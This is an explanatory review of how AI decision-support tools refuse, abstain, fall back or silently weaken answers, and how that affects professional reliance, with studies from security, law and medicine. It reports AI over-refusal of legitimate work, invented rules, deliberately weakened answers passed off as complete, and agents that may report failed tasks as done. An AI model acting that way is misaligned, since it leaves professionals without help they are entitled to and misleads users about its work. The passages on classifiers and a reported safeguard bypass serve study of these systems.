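# Unexplained refusals and opaque outputs of AI decision-support tools: effects on professional reliance and error

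## What refusals and opaque outputs are, and how reliance is measured

A decision-support tool is software that advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. Doctors use such tools to weigh diagnoses, lawyers to find cases, lenders and analysts to score risk, and engineers to write and test code. Some tools use large language models, which generate text in reply to a written request. Others use narrower models that predict one thing, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Either kind can give no answer, or give one without reasons.

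Suppose a network engineer pastes the log of a break-in into an assistant and asks how the attacker got in. The assistant replies only that it cannot help with this request. The engineer is left without advice and cannot tell whether a word in the log set off a filter, whether the tool lacks the knowledge, or whether a reworded question would get through. Now suppose a hospital physician with a breathless patient opens a diagnostic tool, which shows the word "pneumonia" beside the number 72. Nothing on the screen connects the number to the X-ray, the blood results or the patient's age, so the physician has advice but cannot tell how much to trust it.

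### What the user can and cannot see

A refusal occurs when a tool declines to do what the user asked, because of a policy or because it lacks knowledge. An unexplained refusal gives the user no usable reason. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the unexplained refusal "I'm unable to answer that question." Their explained version added that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

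Sometimes an application cannot explain a refusal because it receives no specific reason itself. *Refusals and fallback*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, describes what an application receives when a safety classifier (an automated check for risky content) stops a request. The response carries a "refusal" marker and contains no text if the block came before any output. Two fields can hold a policy category and a short explanation, but both stay empty when the refusal matches no named category.

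Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. About 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to policy and 1% to a lack of capability; 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o, one of the older models tested, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. In another 2% of all requests, a safety filter returned only an error, which the researchers describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". Because every prompt was harmful by design, these figures show how models word refusals but don't measure how often professionals encounter them. A stated reason may also be useless in practice. A reply that cites "my guidelines" counts as policy-based, but the engineer still has to guess which line of the log to remove.

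An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the developer's policy would allow. Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its cybersecurity block. If the tool gives no reason for a refusal, the user cannot tell whether it is an over-refusal or one the developer intended.

In an abstention, also called deferral, the tool withholds a prediction it could have made and leaves that judgement to the person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their tool gave each of these three causes a score from 0 to 100. When it abstained on a cause, the message "the model defers to you" replaced that score and the others stayed on the screen. Clinicians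 therefore knew which judgement was missing, but not what the prediction was or why the tool had withheld it. Before starting, clinicians in the group shown these messages had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

A fallback passes a declined request to another, usually less capable, model, which answers it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users of the company's apps see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. They do not see how the original model's answer would have differed. The cause of the block can also be unclear, because the safety checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so a phrase in an attached document can trigger it.

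Hidden weakening, in which a tool deliberately answers less well than it could without telling the user, gives the user the least information. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally treated requests about developing frontier language models this way, Fortune (2026) reported. The user saw an ordinary answer, with no cue to check it more carefully than any other. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the model's system card, the developer's technical account of it, as stating that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic apologised and announced in June 2026 that it would make them visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Its revised card describes a fallback to another model instead.

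An opaque output is a score, label or answer given without reasons or sources the user can inspect. Examples are the physician's 72 and the scores in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which appeared on a colour bar running from "unlikely" to "likely". The model in that study used the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell which of these affected it.

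An explanation is anything shown with an output to indicate why it was given, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a written rationale, a list of factors, or a citation. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and a rationale can read well without being faithful. Explanations matter partly because they can change how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. A lawyer can open a cited judgment and read the paragraph, but a physician given only the number 72 has to work through the diagnosis again.

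### Errors of reliance

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. Both terms describe single decisions. Abandonment is a longer pattern in which a person stops using the tool, either entirely or for one kind of task. For example, an engineer might stop asking an assistant about security logs but still use it to write code.

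Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is best. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions as a measure of reliance. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that clinicians should rely on AI only when its advice deserves it, so the aim is not to increase trust.

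Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, though people can also follow wrong advice after weighing the evidence carefully. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a professional acts on wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where a professional fails to act because the tool gave no prompt.

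Failing to treat a patient can be an error of either commission or omission. A physician who withholds antibiotics because the tool showed a wrongly low score for pneumonia has followed wrong advice, which is an error of commission. If the tool had shown nothing and the physician took the blank for an all-clear, withholding antibiotics would be an error of omission. Opaque outputs mainly create a risk of errors of commission, and clinicians do follow wrong predictions. Refusals and abstentions can lead to errors of omission.

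### Two measures of appropriate reliance

An older way to score reliance takes the cases where the AI was right and counts how often the person's final answer was right, then takes the cases where the AI was wrong and counts how often the person's final answer was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes influence with coincidence. A person who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may have held the same view all along. To separate the two, the researchers have the person decide first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. They drop every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, since nobody can observe reliance there, and compute two shares from the rest:

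- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Each measure ranges from 0 to 1. The rate of under-reliance is one minus the first measure, and the rate of over-reliance is one minus the second. In an example with 100 yes-or-no cases, we can assume that the person keeps their initial answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

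| Who is right at first | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | Keeps the answer | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the person | 15 | Holds firm in 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/25, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 9/15, also 0.60. The person alone would have got 70 cases right (55 + 15) and the AI alone 80 (55 + 25). Together they reach 79. In general, for this set of cases:

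final accuracy = 55 + (25 × relative AI reliance) + (15 × relative self-reliance)

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0 on the two measures and gets 80 right, while someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1 and gets 70. Perfect judgement about when to switch would yield 95. The advice helped the person in the example get 79 right, nine more than alone but one fewer than by always following the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so this person's reliance doesn't qualify. It would have qualified, with 81 right, if the person had held firm in 11 of the 15 cases instead of 9.

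The person has a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. When the two disagreed, the person sided with the AI in 21 of 40 cases, choosing its answer 60% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Siding with the AI equally often but at random would have produced about 75 correct answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes the loss from relying too much or too little overall from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. A general warning to trust the tool less addresses only the first loss.

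The choice of measure also changes what an over-reliance rate means. In the example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases and the person's final answer is wrong in 11 of them, so the older method gives a rate of 55%. For the same decisions, Schemmer's method gives 6 out of 15, or 40%, because it leaves out the five cases where the person's initial answer was also wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's, so over-reliance rates from different experiments are often not comparable.

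Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice from a model that was generally 86% accurate. They chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw no explanations switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in only 29.59% of the relevant cases, and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 71.87%. Their accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. Following all of the advice would have lowered it further, to 50%, so the low rate of switching to correct advice is not in itself a reason to follow the tool more.

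Most of the evidence comes from studies of lay people or crowd workers, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The measures also require an initial decision recorded before the advice appears, which professionals rarely make in ordinary work. A physician, for example, may open the tool before or while forming a view.

### What to measure when the tool gives no advice

Both measures count only cases in which the AI's advice was right or wrong, so they leave out refusals, which give the user no advice to follow or reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* also leaves them out, because it defines its reliance problem only for cases in which the person receives a recommendation. If the AI abstains on one diagnosis, that abstention is likewise not counted, even when the other scores remain visible.

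Both measures can fail to detect serious harm. Suppose the tool in the 100-case example refuses 20 of the 55 cases that it and the person would both have got right. The cases where they disagree don't change, so both measures stay at 0.60 however the person handles the refused cases. If the person handles them as well as before, final accuracy is still 79%. If the person takes the refusals to mean that nothing is wrong and gets ten of those cases wrong, accuracy falls to 69%, below the 70% that the person reaches without the tool.

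Accuracy therefore has to be compared with a no-tool baseline, and over all cases, including the refused ones. Researchers have often simulated this comparison instead of testing it directly. They collect human and AI decisions separately, combine them, and assume that a person who learns of an abstention decides as if the tool did not exist. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each treated three patients without AI and then six with it, and one group's tool abstained on predictions likely to mislead. The assumption failed in one important respect, because clinicians who knew that the tool had abstained left more conditions untreated than they did at baseline. The researchers could detect this because they counted missed and unnecessary treatments separately. The unaided cases always came first, however, so practice or fatigue may account for part of any difference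 from the baseline.

Researchers also need to record what the person turns to after a refusal. When a user of Anthropic's apps has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it to a less capable model. An engineer might also ask a colleague, search the web, paste the log into an unapproved tool, or give up on the question. These options differ in how often they lead to a right answer and how much checking they require.

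It takes longer to find out whether a person returns to the tool. Nahar and colleagues had 599 participants complete 18 interactions each and asked how satisfied they were, how accurate the answers seemed and what they thought of the system. Such ratings may be a sign of abandonment, but confirming it requires records of use over weeks or months, broken down by type of task, because an engineer who stopped using the tool only for security questions would still count as a regular user in the overall figures. Few studies follow people for that long. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score each interaction separately and that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time.

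## How refusals are produced, and which professional requests they catch

A request goes through several stages before the user sees a reply, and a refusal can start at any of them. Suppose the network engineer with the break-in log uses an assistant built by a security software vendor on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The engineer types a question and attaches the log. The vendor's software adds standing instructions, which the engineer never sees, about what the assistant is for and how to format answers. All of this goes to Anthropic's servers, where the model generates a reply and a separate safety classifier checks the exchange. The result returns to the vendor's software, which shows some or all of it to the engineer.

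### Where the reason can get lost

The vendor's instructions can cause a refusal directly, for instance by limiting the assistant to questions about the vendor's own products. They can also trigger the classifier. Anthropic has a refusal category for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply, and it warns developers that the wording that triggers it may be in the standing instructions or a tool description. The engineer could then get a refusal to a harmless question because of a sentence somebody else wrote. A vendor trying to make its assistant less opaque could easily write such a sentence, though Anthropic does let vendors ask the model to explain an answer briefly, give its evidence or recap what it did.

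Models also refuse requests because developers train them to decline dangerous ones. The model generates these refusals as ordinary text, the same way it generates answers. A refusal may include a reason, but that reason is also generated and may not be why the model refused. In September 2025, Anthropic listed these refusals as standard text responses, with no code to distinguish them. A vendor that counted only coded refusals would have underestimated how often the model refused its users' requests.

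The classifier can stop a response regardless of what the model would have written. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Claude Opus 5. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A second model then judges the input and output of anything the probe flags. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic introduced probes in February 2026, the company acknowledged they would create friction for legitimate security researchers.

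According to Anthropic's September 2025 documentation, a classifier refusal came with no message, so developers had to write one for their users. By 2026, a refusal could include a short explanation and one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, the reproduction of the model's reasoning, or other harms. The sample explanation for cybersecurity is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

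The engineer can tell from that sentence that a policy blocked the request, not a gap in the tool's knowledge, but can't tell which line of the log caused the block. Google's interface for its Gemini models also returned coded reasons for blocked requests in 2025, and one of the codes was "OTHER". More specific reasons would help the engineer, but they would also help anyone testing what a classifier lets through.

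The vendor's software can lose the reason for a refusal even when the vendor receives it. Web services attach a status code to each response, with 200 meaning success and 400 or above meaning an error. A classifier refusal arrives with code 200, so software that checks only for error codes treats it as a finished answer, which is empty if the block came before any output. The engineer may then see a blank panel and be unable to tell a policy block from a software fault. Software that does check for refusals can still replace Anthropic's explanation with a generic apology.

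A block can also come partway through a reply. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. If the vendor's software leaves it on the screen, the engineer may read three of the attacker's five steps and think the list is complete. According to the 2025 documentation, the vendor's software also had to remove or change the refused message before the conversation went on, or the refusals would continue. An engineer whose software skipped this step would see harmless follow-up questions fail, and might reasonably conclude that the tool refuses the whole subject.

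Such faults are harder to catch when no person is reading the replies. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical automated agent that detects a break-in, analyses the malware and secures the system. They warn that if a model refuses one of these steps, the agent may fail silently and report the task as complete, though they did not observe such a failure.

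### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both have been firmer about disclosing refusals than about explaining them. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, requires the model to tell users what it cannot help with, though not always why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. A vendor's instructions cannot override this requirement. The constitution also forbids the model from presenting a deliberately weakened answer as a full one.

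OpenAI wrote in the first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule. But it had found that citing a rule could sound preachy or accusatory, and that models sometimes invented rules, such as a ban on pictures of fruit with human features. For the time being, it chose to have models say plainly that they can't help, with little apology. Invented rules are a more serious problem for professionals than a preachy tone, because a lawyer who believes one may stop using the tool for a whole class of permitted work.

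Both documents govern what the model writes. When a classifier stops a response before the model writes anything, what the user learns depends on the refusal code and the vendor.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

A classifier can err by missing a harmful request or by blocking a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic chooses to accept more blocking of harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes requests as lying on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. Anthropic's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with a strip of probably benign ones that the company calls the safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against users who try to trick the classifier, since a minor success may only get them a low-risk answer.

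To illustrate the effect of a wide margin with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 100,000 biology questions are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin might catch 90 of them and block 1% of the harmless questions, or about 11 harmless questions for each harmful one caught. A classifier with a very wide margin might catch 99 and block half of the harmless questions, or about 500 for each harmful one caught. Whether nine more catches justify some 49,000 more mistaken blocks depends on how bad a single miss would be. Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

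When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that tests had shown the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful work can look much like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

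In August Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then built new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that harmful and dual-use research requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends) still generally triggered it. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

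The 85% is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show what share of biology questions the classifier still blocks. It is also unclear which requests the figure covers: biology-related fallbacks in general, as in the August announcement, or only benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, as in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September. Specialists gained much less, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

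When a toxicologist's routine question triggers the classifier, the refusal may be intended rather than a false positive, because Anthropic's policy is to block dual-use toxicology on this model. Counts of false positives leave out intended refusals, so they can fall steeply while a whole profession remains as restricted as before.

Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity safeguards before loosening them. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards in June, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. That figure reflects both a more precise classifier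 and a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (a simulated attack authorised by the system's owner), writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to Opus models.

Anthropic's pricing suggests that its cybersecurity classifier was still blocking a good deal of harmless work after its biology classifier had largely stopped doing so. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if it falls under biology, competing AI models or the reproduction of reasoning, because the company measures few false positives in those categories. It does not charge for refusals under cybersecurity or other harms.

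SecurityWeek reported that in early use at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a fallback, so few users may notice any of this. But that figure is an average over all users, including people who never ask about security or biology. The remaining sessions, up to 5%, could come mostly from a few professions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task, but it doesn't say what work they did.

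### Over-refusal in security work

Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate defensive purpose. Of the three models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

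The models refused most often on the tasks where a defender under attack most needs help. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a system's settings to close off attacks), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no request that the researchers classed as log analysis, but a request to find malware in a log would have counted as malware analysis, because the researchers put each request under the first of eight headings that its words matched, and log analysis came last.

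Requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the requests were not matched pairs differing by one word, so some of the gap may come from what the students wanted to do. The words also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests, because the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one. Roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none.

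In another analysis that supports this conclusion, the researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program that checked only for attack words and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers infer that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, whatever the user's purpose. Defenders can hardly avoid this resemblance because they ask about the same malware as attackers.

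Requests were refused more often when students said the work was authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other requests). Students might have added such statements mainly to riskier requests, so the researchers also tested versions with the statement removed and the technical content kept. These versions were refused 13.7% of the time, which suggests that the statement itself had an effect. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests with both attack words and a statement of authorisation, but judging by the published rates, this figure is based on only about ten requests.

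Campbell and colleagues suggest two causes but don't test either. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned from attackers' false justifications to treat any justification as a warning sign.

The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers used software that searched for typical phrases, and they counted both outright denials and generic advice that avoided the specifics as refusals. When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, the software had flagged 50% as refusals, but a majority of the three agreed on only 35%. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% can't simply be reduced by the same proportion, because the checked sample evidently had a far higher share of flagged responses than the full set.

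These percentages don't apply to current models, because all three models predate the probes, the reason codes and the more permissive vulnerability policy of Fable 5.1. Defenders still meet refusals from at least one developer, though. Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that the conservative safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

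### Over-refusal in legal and clinical work

To keep case files confidential, some courts and law firms run small language models on their own computers instead of using a commercial service. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four such models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen 3 8B and Apertus 8B. They used 1,000 prompts about violence, sex, harm, illegal acts and unethical conduct from OR-Bench, a public collection of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. They ran each prompt on its own, and again after a sentence presenting the user as a defence lawyer or as legal counsel for a national supreme court. The models ran locally with no outside classifier, so the results reflect only the models' trained behavior.

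Adding a legal role to the prompt made Llama, Gemma and Apertus refuse 2 to 20 times as often, and the supreme-court role had a larger average effect than the lawyer role. Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a role, and adding a role made no significant difference. For Gemma and Apertus, the polite professional introduction led to more refusals than an open attempt to override the model's restrictions.

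A large relative increase in refusals can start from a very low rate. On French prompts about violence, Apertus's refusal rate rose sixteenfold, from 2% to 32%. Llama's rate on French prompts about illegal acts less than doubled, from 35% to 62%, but a lawyer would find Llama much more obstructive than Apertus.

The researchers then tested the models on real documents. They split the factual sections of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court criminal judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information from each. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs the models refused, first without a role and then with the supreme-court role.

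| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8 → 69.0 | 1.4 → 3.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| French | 12.5 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| German | 25.6 → 28.5 | 0.8 → 2.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

The effect on real judgments is severe for Llama in English, substantial for Apertus in French, and absent for Gemma, although Gemma had reacted to the legal role on the OR-Bench prompts. A general benchmark, or a test in another language, could therefore mislead a court about its own tool. The supreme-court sentence was realistic, since the researchers adapted it from prompts in use at a national supreme court. Kucherenko and colleagues recommend that institutions check both the quality of a model's answers and whether it reliably answers legitimate requests.

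The study covers only models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it can't show whether a lawyer using GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 would have the same problem. Llama 3.1, which did worst on the judgments, is also the oldest of the four. Its results, like those of the cyber-defence study, show that stating a professional role can backfire, but Qwen's results show that not every model reacts this way.

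There is less evidence about clinicians. Anthropic's August announcement implies that for about two months Fable 5 had been passing on many ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic does not report how many of these came from clinicians or how often the classifier blocked a clinician by mistake. Kucherenko and colleagues think medicine probably has the same problem as law, but they did not test this. A clinical equivalent of the competition study would need requests that doctors and nurses wrote during their work, and a judgement on whether each refusal was warranted.

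The restrictions also depend on which model a hospital has chosen. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions did not trigger a fallback on Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic considered that model less dangerous in those fields. Before the August update, two doctors with the same question about a toxin could have had different experiences with two Anthropic products, so neither would have learned much about the question itself from a refusal.

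### Verified access

Anyone can type that they are a defender or a researcher, so the claim is weak evidence. Developers have begun to check users' credentials in advance and loosen the safeguards for those who qualify. Vetted professionals then no longer have to argue for permission in each request.

Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program for security work. Escape, a security company and member, describes two levels of restriction. Anthropic blocks activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and makes no exceptions. By default it also blocks dual-use work, such as developing tools for simulated attacks, but verified defenders can apply to have that block adjusted. In August 2026 members could use Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October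 Anthropic divided the programme into three levels of access and added Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards for vetted users.

Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described life-science research tasks as blocked in the company's most capable model, while reporting results that Anthropic's own staff obtained with Mythos and Opus models. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program it developed with the US government.

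The same division continues in the models of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Researchers can now apply for the life-sciences programme and security teams for the cybersecurity one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gaps between the two models' test scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene, so the gaps roughly measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The gap was larger on a programming test two months earlier, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. These scores are averages, and a specialist whose daily work consists of the blocked tasks loses far more than they suggest. Anthropic lists no Fable 5.2 score for cybersecurity or protein design.

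OpenAI has taken a similar route in security. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted teams through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026). A June update scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the general model GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI also started a partner programme as part of measures to let vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. Anthropic's November comparison includes a GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI has kept a separate security model in its next generation.

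Verification helps only people whose employers can get it. In September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, while working with the government to extend access abroad. An equally qualified engineer at a firm outside the programme faces the same safeguards as an anonymous user. Anthropic's two programmes cover only security and the life sciences, so neither would help a lawyer whose locally run model refuses to summarise a paragraph of a criminal judgment.

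## How people respond to a refusal with and without a reason

Professionals outside the verification programmes have to decide for themselves what to do when a tool refuses, and a reason could help. A lawyer who learns that one violent paragraph triggered the refusal can summarise it by hand and use the tool for the rest of the judgment. Without a reason, the lawyer may give up on using the tool for that judgment. Experiments on refusals, however, have mostly measured how people feel about them.

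### How a reason changes satisfaction

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies. One study covered things a language model was technically unable to do, and the other covered things its policies restricted. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

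Nahar and colleagues tested whether giving a reason still helps when refusals are repeated. They divided 599 US adults recruited online into five groups. Each participant saw 18 questions on general topics such as health, law and finance, each followed by a reply that the researchers had prepared with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only answers, nine true and nine false. In the other four groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, with or without a reason, and half of the answers were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and also rated how accurate each answer seemed. The table shows their average satisfaction with the refusals.

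| Refusals among the 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase was statistically significant for people who received two refusals but not for those who received four. The researchers conclude that reasons help only when refusals are infrequent, but the groups also differed in whether the reasons were repeated. The system had only two stock reasons, so people who received two refusals read each reason once, while those who received four read each one twice. This repetition may account for some of the lost benefit, and reasons specific to each question might avoid the problem.

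Even two explained refusals lowered satisfaction with the session as a whole. People in that group rated their 18 replies 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 in the group without refusals. The low ratings of the refusals themselves account for nearly all of this gap:

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 = 3.22

Replacing 1.91, the figure for refusals without a reason, with 1.23 gives 3.14. By this estimate, giving a reason restores about a third of the satisfaction lost after two refusals.

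In all four groups that received refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The difference in rated accuracy was only 0.82 points. Since the average accuracy rating for all answers was 3.50, a typical false answer must have scored about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many participants apparently doubted the false answers without recognising them as false. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings may teach it to guess when it should admit ignorance.

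Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether the system refused often, seldom or never, although one might expect people to trust a tool more if it sometimes declines to answer. Their equal ratings were justified, because half of the answers were false in every group, so refusals were no guide to the accuracy of the other answers. Participants also didn't learn which answers were true. The experiment can't show what would happen over months with a tool that was more likely to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong.

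Refusals also did not change the system's average overall rating, which covered competence, trust and intention to use it again. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers, so the users who most dislike refusals may also be the most likely to be misled by a system that guesses.

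The refusal rates in the experiment were 11% and 22%. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates, with models refusing 1.2% to 3.9% of requests to repeat Wikipedia text. Models refused the student cyber-defenders 7% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, which is closer to the experiment's rates. The results for frequent refusals may therefore be the relevant ones for security staff.

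### Partial answers that look complete

The system in that experiment refused for lack of knowledge. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals on safety grounds, which are closer to those that biologists and security staff meet. Each of 480 US adults read eight exchanges with a chatbot and imagined having a particular motive for each question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The replies took five forms:

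- Direct refusal: the model declines and says nothing more.
- Explained refusal: the model declines and says why.
- Redirection: the model declines the specific request but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: the model gives general information, leaves out the specifics and does not mention that it has done so.
- Full compliance: the model answers the question.

Participants preferred full compliance whether their assigned motive was harmless or malicious, and they rated direct refusal lowest. Partial compliance came second, with less than half the negative effect of direct refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. Explained refusal and redirection came next, with explained refusal slightly ahead, particularly on transparency. The type of reply also predicted what participants thought the model should have done, even after the researchers controlled for motive,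 so users' ratings are weak evidence of whether a refusal was justified.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general design, though they also say it creates an "illusion of compliance". Partial compliance of this kind is a form of hidden weakening. The reply stays on the subject, sounds cooperative and contains no "I can't", which makes it pleasant to read but also removes the cue that would send a professional to another source.

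Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks which medicines make an overdose of a certain sedative more dangerous, and gets a fluent paragraph about alcohol, opioids and differences between patients. If the model has deliberately left out two less obvious medicines, nothing in the paragraph shows it. If the pharmacist had asked for a dose, a missing number would have been obvious, but a gap in a list is harder to notice because the reader has to know the full list already. Participants in the experiment rated replies in an imagined role and did not have to act on them, so their ratings can't show how often such a gap would lead to a mistake.

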